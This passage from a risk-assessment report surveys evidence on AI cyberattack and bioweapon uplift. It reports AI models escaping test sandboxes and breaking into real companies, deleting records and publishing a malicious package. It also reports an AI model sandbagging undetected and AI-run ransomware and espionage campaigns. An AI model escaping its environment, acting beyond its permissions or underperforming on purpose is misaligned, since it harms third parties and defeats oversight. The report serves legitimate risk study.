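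The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Like the ranges, the study therefore lacked defenders trying to stop the attacks, although the machines were real and nobody had planted the weaknesses. Participants also had to avoid phishing and anything destructive. Real penetration tests usually last one to two weeks, and the professionals might have pulled ahead with more time. But the models date from 2025. The GPT-5 version also cost about $18 an hour, compared with about $60 for a professional, so an attacker could have partly made up for the model's weaknesses by running more copies.

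Some evidence also comes from live systems at many companies. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* cites a report by XBOW that the company's hacking agent ranked first on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report flaws to the affected companies. This shows that an agent can find many real flaws, but it doesn't give a success rate, because the ranking doesn't count the systems on which the agent found nothing.

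### Break-ins during evaluations

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune (2026), the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and describes three incidents. In September, Anthropic added a fourth and said a search of roughly 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as serious. In all four, the model was working on a capture-the-flag task in an environment built by Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration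 error had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In four separate runs it got into the company's systems. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it before the repository removed it, within an hour.
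- An internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January, after it was unable to abort its task.

Google's Gemini did something similar in May. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and found working login details in public code repositories in the other two. Google said the model stopped each time it recognized a real company and did no damage. The company made the incidents public only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them, in September. Meta confirmed one break-in, which Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also attributes to a configuration error.

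These are the clearest cases of test skills carrying over to real targets. The models were doing capture-the-flag tasks when they left the test environment, and the same methods worked on real systems. The methods were crude. In its July report, Anthropic mentions weak passwords and services that required no login, and says that its models did not find or exploit any complex vulnerabilities. Neither of the two companies Anthropic had contacted by then had noticed the intrusion. A test range without defenders is therefore realistic for some companies.

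The success rate of such attacks is much less clear. Six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, but most runs never involved a real company, and nobody counted the runs in which a model attacked one and failed, so these figures don't give a success rate. The 9,000 scanned targets help show why weak defences matter so much. If only one target in 1,000 were weak enough for a model to break into, an attacker who wanted a particular company would nearly always fail, but one who would take any victim and could try 9,000 would almost certainly find a weak one. A range measures the chance of breaking into one given network, which is closer to the problem of attacking a particular company, but many criminals will take any victim.

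The cases at the four developers are also not fully independent. Irregular ran the exercises for Anthropic and Google, and Rediff reports that Irregular also took part in the evaluations behind Meta's and OpenAI's breaches, so the number of incidents partly reflects one supplier's mistakes. But a faulty connection does not explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model also took unauthorised actions.

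Some of the models stopped on their own, which limited the harm but is weak evidence of what they could have done, and a criminal would have no reason to let them stop. When Anthropic replayed its research model from the point where it had recognized a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

The Hugging Face breach took more skill than the other incidents, because OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of the test environment. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, treats OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts as preliminary because they come from organisations involved in the events, and notes that neither establishes how often such incidents happen.

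### Attacks by criminals and states

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. According to Irregular, the operators routinely checked Claude's output, which contained errors such as reports of vulnerabilities that did not exist.

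If a handful means five, about one attempt in six succeeded, at a time when the best models solved 82% of Cybench. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a real-world discount of about 0.2. This is a weak estimate because the group picked organisations for their value, presumably not for their weakness, and skilled people steered the attack throughout. Outsiders also can't check the account in detail because Anthropic published no code samples or network records from the campaign.

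The evidence from 2026 comes largely from Google's threat researchers, who report on AI misuse every few months. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift from early experiments with AI to industrial-scale use. One criminal group had used AI to build an attack on a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The group planned to use the attack on many targets at once, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that mistakes in the group's own implementation probably interfered. The operation apparently failed at a more ordinary step than building the attack, which is the part that benchmarks test.

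A second attack, in the spring, succeeded. An attacker who had already broken into one organisation's cloud account gave an AI coding tool a prompt and a set of instructions. In under six hours, the attacker planned, built and ran a campaign that stole thousands of login details from other organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). The AI agents scanned for weaknesses and fixed their own errors without help. Even so, Google said in September that it had not yet seen criminals use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

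By November that statement needed qualifying. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* describes a system found on an exposed server. The system examined software updates to find the flaws they fixed, wrote attacks on those flaws and launched them, with no human involved in those stages. Google still distinguished this from a fully autonomous attack.

The FBI issued an alert the same month about ARTEX, an open-source hacking agent (not to be confused with ARTEMIS) that criminals have used since at least August. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) lists banks, governments and hospitals among its targets. An FBI post reproduced in The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) links ARTEX to an October attack on the software company ConnectWise, in which the attackers tried to log in to the accounts of more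 than 2,250 customer organisations. The post doesn't give the number of successful logins.

The best-documented case of damage is an extortion attack that the security company Sysdig disclosed in July 2026 and named JadePuffer. Shivam's *First AI-run ransomware attack highlights emerging cyber threat landscape* describes how an AI agent entered through a server with an old, unpatched flaw, collected login details and moved on to a company database. When one login failed, the agent diagnosed the problem and fixed its own code in 31 seconds. It then encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and wiped entire databases. Sysdig called the attack fully agentic, but ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* reports that a person had set up the infrastructure, found the first login details and chosen the victim.

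### Do costs and incentives decide the harm?

Before any of these attacks came to light, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a benchmark covers only part of one component of risk, the frequency of attacks. Even a capable model will cause little harm if attackers have no reason to use it. Attackers are more likely to adopt AI if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many victims at once, lets less skilled people carry out attacks, or gets past defences at least as well as their current methods. The harm then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many more people can attack.

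Phishing is Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example. The FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022 and language models write convincing fraudulent emails at almost no cost. An industry group that tracks phishing recorded a sudden drop that March, which it attributed to the closure of a service offering free web addresses. If losing free addresses hurts phishers that much, writing the emails was probably never what held them back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also draw on earlier research to suggest that some scammers may write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. In that case, a test of how convincing a model's emails are would measure the wrong thing. They allow that phishing may instead have failed to rise because criminals adopt new tools slowly.

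Slow adoption looks like a better explanation now than it did in 2025, at least for hacking. Within two years, criminals and state groups had taken up AI agents, largely for the reasons the paper lists. Google's researchers name the price of the best models and of computing power as one of the main barriers for attackers, but attackers can also steal access. Help Net Security reports that one server held more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including access keys for AI services. A criminal may therefore pay less than the $168 that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost on AISI's hardest range.

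The sources disagree about how much skill attackers need when they use AI. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. Arete, a security company, concluded from a campaign against one maker's firewalls that AI makes attackers more efficient at scale but does not replace technical skill. Both could be right if a novice with an AI agent can break into neglected systems but only an expert can break into better-maintained ones.

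Evasion turned out to matter less than the paper suggests. Google's researchers say the new tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that defenders can spot. Attackers use them anyway, probably because enough victims have nobody watching or react too slowly. In TechTarget's *First fully agentic ransomware attack sparks readiness concerns*, Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos calls such attacks "noisy, but fast" and says that defenders who detect them must act immediately. A model's mediocre evasion skill (Irregular measured 52% for GPT-6 Astra) therefore gives some protection to a company with a good security team, but very little to one without.

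Novelty mattered even less. JadePuffer used only old weaknesses, and the models from Anthropic and Google got into companies by simple methods such as guessing weak passwords. Ross McKerchar, also of Sophos, argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the outcome still depends on the security basics of the past three decades. Sophos sells security, but the cases support him. Benchmarks that test whether models can find unknown flaws measure an ability that most of these attackers didn't need. The system Google described in November is a partial exception. It attacked flaws that a software maker had already fixed, but its advantage was speed, because it could strike before companies installed the update.

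Incentives explain how many people attack and whom they choose much better than they explain how much each victim loses. JadePuffer failed as a business. Its operator never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the files by paying, and the payment address was an example from Bitcoin documentation. An attacker sensibly pursuing profit would have kept the data recoverable. The victim lost it because the operation was incompetent. When Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records, there was no attacker with a motive.

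### From break-in to damage

Reports of AI-enabled attacks nearly always count break-ins (unauthorised access) but seldom measure the damage, which is what the system's owner or the owner's customers lose as a result.

| Case | Extent of the break-in | People's part | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 test | one company, in four runs | set the exercise | user data copied, records deleted |
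| Mythos 5 test | 15 systems, then one company's database | set the exercise | none reported beyond the access |
| Gemini test | three companies | set the exercise | none, according to Google |
| Espionage campaign | a handful of about 30 organisations | chose targets, approved main steps | data stolen, value unknown |
| Six-hour credential theft | thousands of login details | first break-in, prompt and instructions | unknown |
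| JadePuffer | one victim | infrastructure, first login details, choice of victim | over 1,300 records and entire databases lost |
| ConnectWise | over 2,250 organisations' accounts tried | unknown | unknown |

Counts of affected systems or stolen login details can overstate or understate the harm. Fifteen systems ran Mythos 5's malicious package. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in sealed environments to check them for malware. But one of those companies leaked its login details in the process, and the model used them to get into a live database. The thousands of login details stolen in the six-hour campaign may have been very valuable, or their owners may have changed them before they could be used. The harm to JadePuffer's victim depends largely on whether it kept backups, which no test of an AI model could reveal. The harm from espionage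 is even harder to measure, because a victim may never find out what a stolen document was used for.

Surveys of victims don't show how much harm AI adds to cyber attacks. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* covers a poll of 1,200 IT and security professionals by Semperis, a security company. Of the ransomware victims, 84% said attackers had used AI, and 59% had paid a ransom at least once. But victims rarely see how their attackers work, and an attack counts towards the 84% whether AI ran the whole operation or only edited the ransom note. The poll also doesn't estimate what these victims would have lost to the same criminals without AI. Researchers could estimate this by comparing particular criminal groups' number of victims and loss per victim before and after the groups adopted an AI agent.

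## Biology question sets and novices who use AI to answer them

There are no real attacks to check against, so judgements of danger in biology rest mostly on question sets. These test only whether the model can do the task, which is the first link in the chain. One large study also covers part of the second link, because it had novices answer the questions with and without AI.

### What the questions ask

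Ho and Berg found that developers most often use three public question sets. The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 multiple-choice questions, and Ho and Berg compare many of them to a science quiz. LAB-Bench covers everyday research work, such as finding a result in the literature, reading a figure or working with a DNA sequence. LAB-Bench's troubleshooting questions add errors to published protocols (written laboratory procedures), and Ho and Berg object that a real attacker could look up the correct version.

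The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to the problems that slow people down in a laboratory. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how 68 virologists wrote over 500 questions from their own experience. Other experts reviewed them, and SecureBio dropped any question that a non-expert could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image. A typical question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong. As in the 2026 release, a test-taker who marks one statement wrongly gets no credit for the question.

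Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole set in early 2025 and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates o3's lead. If every question had six statements and a solver judged each one independently, scores of 22.1% and 43.8% would correspond to judging 78% and 87% of the statements correctly. The answer key is also a consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio thinks models do well partly because they have absorbed the consensus of the whole field.

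### Where the newest models stand

Models have since outscored every expert who took the virology test. In SecureBio's testing, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in June (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*), and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% in September, the highest SecureBio had seen. But Astra scored lower than Sol on World Class Biology, another SecureBio test, which covers very rare knowledge (61.6% compared with 67.6%).

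OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports the company's own results on four troubleshooting tests. For three of them, the threshold is roughly the score that an expert in the top fifth would get. For the tacit knowledge test, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
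| ProtocolQA, short answer | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench, short answer | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra's training makes it refuse some hazardous questions, so a low score can reflect unwillingness to answer. The result of the tacit knowledge test depends on how one counts these refusals. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused 16. If it had done as well on the refused questions as on the 44 it answered, it would have scored about 86%, which is above the threshold.

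ProtocolQA is the exception. It is part of LAB-Bench, whose multiple-choice form Ho and Berg already considered largely saturated in June 2025. Without the answer options, a much newer model still falls short of the experts on ProtocolQA. The options probably make the questions much easier, and an attacker would not have them.

### Novices with AI against novices with the internet

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people, mostly from fields such as English or psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had studied science or engineering and could program, usually did one coding task each, with or without AI. Participants with AI could consult several mid-2025 models and compare their answers.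 They had up to 13 hours for the longest task, a virology design problem, and an hour and a half for each question of the virology test.

The main result is that novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, so novices with AI were right roughly three and a half times as often.

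On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for experts without AI. On a similar test about especially dangerous human pathogens, the novices' score rose from 10.4% to 41.3% with AI, compared with 31.0% for experts. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, all except molecular biology, where they scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%. But the novices had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. The extra time makes the comparison of skill unfair, but it matters less for estimating danger because an attacker can take an extra hour.

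AI did not help novices on the 13-hour task. Those with AI scored 53.4% and those without it scored 58.2%, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers had given everyone the published paper the task was based on, and they suspect this removed most of AI's advantage. If so, much of the uplift on other tasks may have come from AI helping novices find the right information.

Another task was to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Both groups scored zero on this task, which is among those most directly relevant to a weapon, and that result can't be seen in the average of 4.16.

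Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They infer this from what participants wrote, so the figure includes anyone who had trouble but didn't mention it. The participants also hadn't asked for help with an actual attack, which safeguards might have handled differently.

### What people lose of a model's ability

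The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. The table divides the novices' score by the score of a model working alone to show how much of the model's ability remained when a person used it.

| Task set | Novices with AI | Model alone | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) | 0.51 |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) | 0.70 |
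| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | 1.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | 1.32 |

The first two fractions are somewhat harsh on the novices, who could not know in advance which model was best. Even so, they clearly discarded correct answers. On the virology test, o3 alone scored 43.8% on the full set, and the novices scored 27.7% on a sample of 60 questions. If the novices did as well as people without AI (5.1%) whenever o3 was wrong, they must have kept only about 57% of its correct answers.

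The cause was probably poor judgement about when to trust the model. Most participants tried to check its answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to AI tended to do better. Participants who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time.

This loss is not permanent protection, because the participants answering written questions earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, and a determined attacker might try harder or learn to trust the model more. But the real loss could be larger than the study suggests, because the researchers supplied well-formed questions, which a novice in a laboratory would have to come up with alone. SecureBio responds that manuals and the same AI models can bring a beginner to the point where only expert advice would help. That seems plausible, but a study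 that supplies the questions cannot test it.

On the biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard short-answer questions from many fields, novices with AI beat the best model working alone. Some participants had found the questions online, which may have inflated their scores, and the researchers stopped that part of the study early. If the result is real, people don't always make a model less useful, and the score a model gets alone is not an upper limit on what a person can do with it.

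### SecureBio's case for question sets

SecureBio ranks evidence about biological risk in four tiers. Theoretical arguments are the weakest; they got the field started but rarely convince sceptics. Tests that run on a computer are stronger, and uplift trials in real laboratories are stronger still. Actual attacks and near misses would be the strongest evidence, though investigators might still struggle to show that the attacker would have failed without AI.

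The argument for the second tier is largely about cost. A question set costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run on each new model, while a laboratory trial large enough to detect an effect costs millions. SecureBio thinks researchers might manage one such trial a year, so anyone who accepts only laboratory evidence will usually be judging a new model by results from an older one.

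SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", surrogate endpoints like the antibody levels that vaccine researchers use to estimate protection against disease. Researchers would record how participants in a laboratory trial used AI and where it didn't help. If a model didn't help participants avoid a common mistake, the researchers would check whether it also fails a question about that mistake. They would then check whether the difference in uplift between two models matches the difference in their scores on such questions. If it did, a cheap test could estimate the next model's uplift.

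This is the most promising use of question sets, but there is almost no data for it. SecureBio considers only one trial so far to be large enough, the Active Site trial with 153 novices. One trial is too few to calibrate a surrogate, and a relationship fitted to mid-2025 models might not hold for models that score much higher. SecureBio warns that usefulness can jump once a model passes some level, as happened with coding agents.

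### Leaks, saturation and unclear meaning

A model may have seen a test's answers during training. SecureBio keeps some questions private for this reason, but the test environment can also leak clues. In an OpenAI test, the model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some versions of the model inferred that there was only one, because the name of a setting included "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test.

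Saturation is harder to avoid. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Bryce Cai of SecureBio describes many biology tests as "pretty much saturated". OpenAI may retire two of the four tests in the table above for the same reason. Designers can write harder questions. The second version of LAB-Bench, for example, adds free-response questions, according to *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026). But models may have less room to improve than their scores suggest, because SecureBio has found cases where they consistently disagree with the experts' answer key and it is no longer obvious that the key is right.

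Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows how much the choice of test matters. Of the four open-weight models it compares, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b both score about 86% on the biology part of WMDP, but gpt-oss-120b leads by 41% to 27% on text-only virology questions. The four models' rankings on WMDP and BioLP-Bench, which requires finding mistakes in protocols, have a Spearman correlation of between 0 and 0.2, depending on how the tie is treated. Four models are too few to establish how closely the two tests' rankings really agree. But a developer relying on WMDP would have treated Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b as equals, even though gpt-oss-120b was much better at troubleshooting.

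### Why a low score tells more than a high one

Ho and Berg argue that a poor result on these tests is reassuring but a good result is highly ambiguous. Knowledge is necessary for the harm but not sufficient. A model that cannot solve basic laboratory problems is unlikely to guide a novice through a hard project, but even one that can may fail, because the novice also needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

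An example with invented numbers shows how much more a fail changes the estimate of a model's danger than a pass does. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model could guide a novice to a biological weapon. Suppose also that models with this ability pass a question set 95% of the time, and models without it pass 60% of the time. A pass then raises the chance that the new model has the ability from 20% to only 28%, while a fail lowers it to 3%.

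The reassurance from a failed test depends on testers getting the model's best performance. If weak elicitation or refusals meant that dangerous models passed only 60% of the time and harmless ones 40%, a fail would cut the chance that the model is dangerous only to 14%. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 refused to answer over 90% of the questions in the human pathogen test. A model might also underperform deliberately. In experiments designed to provoke this, OpenAI found that Astra could do it without being detected.

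A low score is also weak evidence of safety if people don't need the tested knowledge to cause harm. Astra scored below the expert threshold on ProtocolQA, but anyone can find the correct published protocols. Users may also get what one model lacks from other models, as participants could in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Wrongly judging a model safe could do far more harm than a false alarm, so even a 3% chance of that error may be too high.

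Meta made a weaker claim about its Code World Model. It concluded that the model was unlikely to add meaningful risk because it scored no higher than open-weight models already available. The comparison doesn't show that any of these models are safe, and each release can raise the baseline for the next. Anyone can download the model, but Meta didn't test what it could do after being retrained for harmful purposes.

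Question sets can no longer rule out the danger that the best models could help novices make known weapons, because those models score too high. OpenAI treats Astra as having reached its High threshold as a precaution, and says laboratory trials may change that conclusion. Anthropic likewise treats Claude Mythos 5 as capable of helping with known weapons.

Developers now mostly use low scores to rule out help with novel weapons. OpenAI has four tests for this, in which models predict the results of real experiments, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. On one, which concerns a virus used in gene therapy, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. These tests usefully check answers against laboratory measurements, but OpenAI set the thresholds provisionally, with expert advice. Anthropic also judges that Mythos 5 falls short of helping with novel weapons, but calls this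 "a much less clear judgment" than for its earlier models.

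## Laboratory trials with novices

The best evidence on whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work is the Active Site trial of summer 2025. Participants with AI completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than those with only the internet. Biosecurity researchers have argued ever since about whether this was because the participants lacked practical skill or because the models gave bad advice.

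### How the trial worked

Hong and colleagues designed five tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus. A pipetting exercise came first and a measurement task last. The virus was harmless and could not replicate on its own, and according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* it is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. Completing all five tasks therefore did not show that someone could make a dangerous virus.

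The 77 people in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. They could also use everything available to the 76 people in the internet group. The organisers blocked AI tools for the internet group. Most participants were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main analysis includes the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions.

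Participants worked under some limits that an attacker would not face, as they had 156 hours in total, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help, even on a web forum. But the work was much easier than an attacker's in other ways. The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not require anyone to use the product of one task in the next.

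### Completion rates

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

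The last row shows the main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance. Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but every interval in the table includes 1, the value for no effect.

Cell culture provides the strongest evidence that AI helped. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, a difference that is significant at the usual threshold. But this was one of four single-task comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. If AI had no effect and the four tests were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one significant result.

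### Why nine completions settle so little

If two more people with AI had completed the core tasks and two fewer without it, the totals would have been six with AI and three without, and AI would have appeared to double the chance of success.

The width of the interval follows from the same small numbers. To get an approximate 95% interval for a ratio of two success rates, one multiplies and divides the observed ratio by

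exp(1.96 × √(1/a − 1/m + 1/b − 1/n))

where a of m people succeed in one group and b of n in the other. With 4 of 77 and 5 of 76, the square root is about 0.65 and the factor about 3.6, which gives an interval from 0.22 to 2.8. (Hong and colleagues used a more exact method, hence 0.24 to 2.62.) Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, so recruiting more people helps only if more of them succeed. With ten times as many participants and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to between 0.53 and 1.18.

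The organisers had planned for far more successes, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold benefit in finishing all three tasks would need about 1,200 people in each group. So the main result counts against a very large effect, such as a fivefold one, but it remains possible that AI gave a benefit of up to 2.6-fold or made novices considerably less successful.

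Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once, allowing for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The main result, which concerns the whole core sequence, has the same upper bound by coincidence. For that sequence, the model's estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is suggestive at best.

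The trial allows a rough estimate of the real-world discount between question sets and the laboratory. In a separate study, novices with AI answered questions correctly about three and a half times as often as those without, a gain of 250%. A 42% gain in the laboratory would be 0.17 of that, but anything from zero to about 0.65 fits the trial's interval. The two studies also used different people and tasks. Participants switched freely between models, so the trial provides no evidence about rank agreement.

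### How far people got before they failed

Counting only completed tasks doesn't distinguish someone who failed at the last step from someone who never started, so Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. A larger share of the AI group reached each step, except the final step of molecular cloning. The probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

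The 21 out of 22 result is better evidence of some benefit than the completion rates, but it is weaker than it sounds because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. If the AI group started a task more often, it could stay ahead at every later step without doing any of them better.

Some of the progress would not have led to a working result, because a confident wrong answer gets a novice to the next step as fast as a right one. In molecular cloning, the AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. Models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were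 wrong".

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Heavier AI use did not predict success in cell culture, so the trial provides no evidence that participants would have done better by asking more questions.

### Where the cloning task went wrong

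AI helped least with molecular cloning. Before touching any equipment, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a collection and choose a method for joining them, which takes no manual skill. In the original data, 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, so it looked as if the other 44 had known what to do but failed at the bench.

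In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. They found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. So the researchers recounted the results by what each person had used in their last attempt.

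| Stage | People left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right ones | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Only 29 people could have succeeded at the hands-on step, and counting only them raises the success rate there from 12 of 56 (21%) to 12 of 29 (41%). Of the 65 people who failed the task, 31 made a wrong choice that could have been avoided at the planning stage, nearly twice as many as the 17 who failed because of poor technique at the bench. The other 17 never requested materials.

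The 41% is probably too high for novices in general. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the other 31 might have failed there anyway. If all of them had failed, the rate would be 12 of 60, or 20%. The 41% is also based on only 29 people, so given chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 59%.

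If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to choose correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the molecular cloning task. That is 32%, compared with 18% in the internet group, so the ratio between the two rates would have been about 1.75 instead of 0.85. If none of the additional people who chose correctly could do the bench work, the ratio would have stayed at 0.85. A trial with better models could therefore find either a substantial benefit on this task or no benefit.

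Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that caused participants to fail the task in 2025. The newer models recommend the right pieces of DNA and the right method. They also handle badly written prompts much better, which matters particularly for novices, who often don't know what information to give a model. The generations also differed in a separate test of DNA design, where models older than GPT-5 consistently made an error that would have ruined the result, while GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro avoided it.

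But the reanalysis covers only the AI group. People searching the internet may have made the same wrong choices just as often, and uplift depends on the difference between the groups. The reanalysis also covers only one of the five tasks. It weakens the claim that hands-on skill was the main barrier in molecular cloning, but it doesn't explain why 82% of the AI group did not complete virus production.

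### Is tacit knowledge a barrier?

People who find the trial reassuring usually point to tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. The term covers very different skills, which *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) sorts by how long they take to learn. The paper estimates that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with a supervisor or weeks without one. It estimates that learning to follow a long procedure without missing a step takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years.

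Jia and colleagues at SecureBio argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. These skills are common, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022. The trial partly supports their argument. Without AI or a teacher, 78% of novices passed the pipetting task and 55% kept cells alive throughout the cell culture task, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be harder. But only 12% of the same group succeeded at virus production. The number of graduates is also weak evidence about people who teach themselves, because students have instructors to correct them. Outsiders can hardly check the claim about the simplest route, since publishing the details would be dangerous.

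The 31 people who made wrong choices in the cloning task failed because of bad advice and inexperience, not a lack of dexterity. An experienced biologist would probably have noticed that their plan couldn't work. A model that gives the right answer removes the need for that judgement, but it doesn't teach a novice to handle the equipment.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to the similarly named LAB-Bench, tested AI agents' judgement on 20 decisions from real laboratory work in drug discovery and genomics. The agents received the laboratory's records up to the moment of each decision and were asked what to do next. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the necessary knowledge but had failed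 to see that it mattered. A trained person could give such a hint, but a novice usually couldn't.

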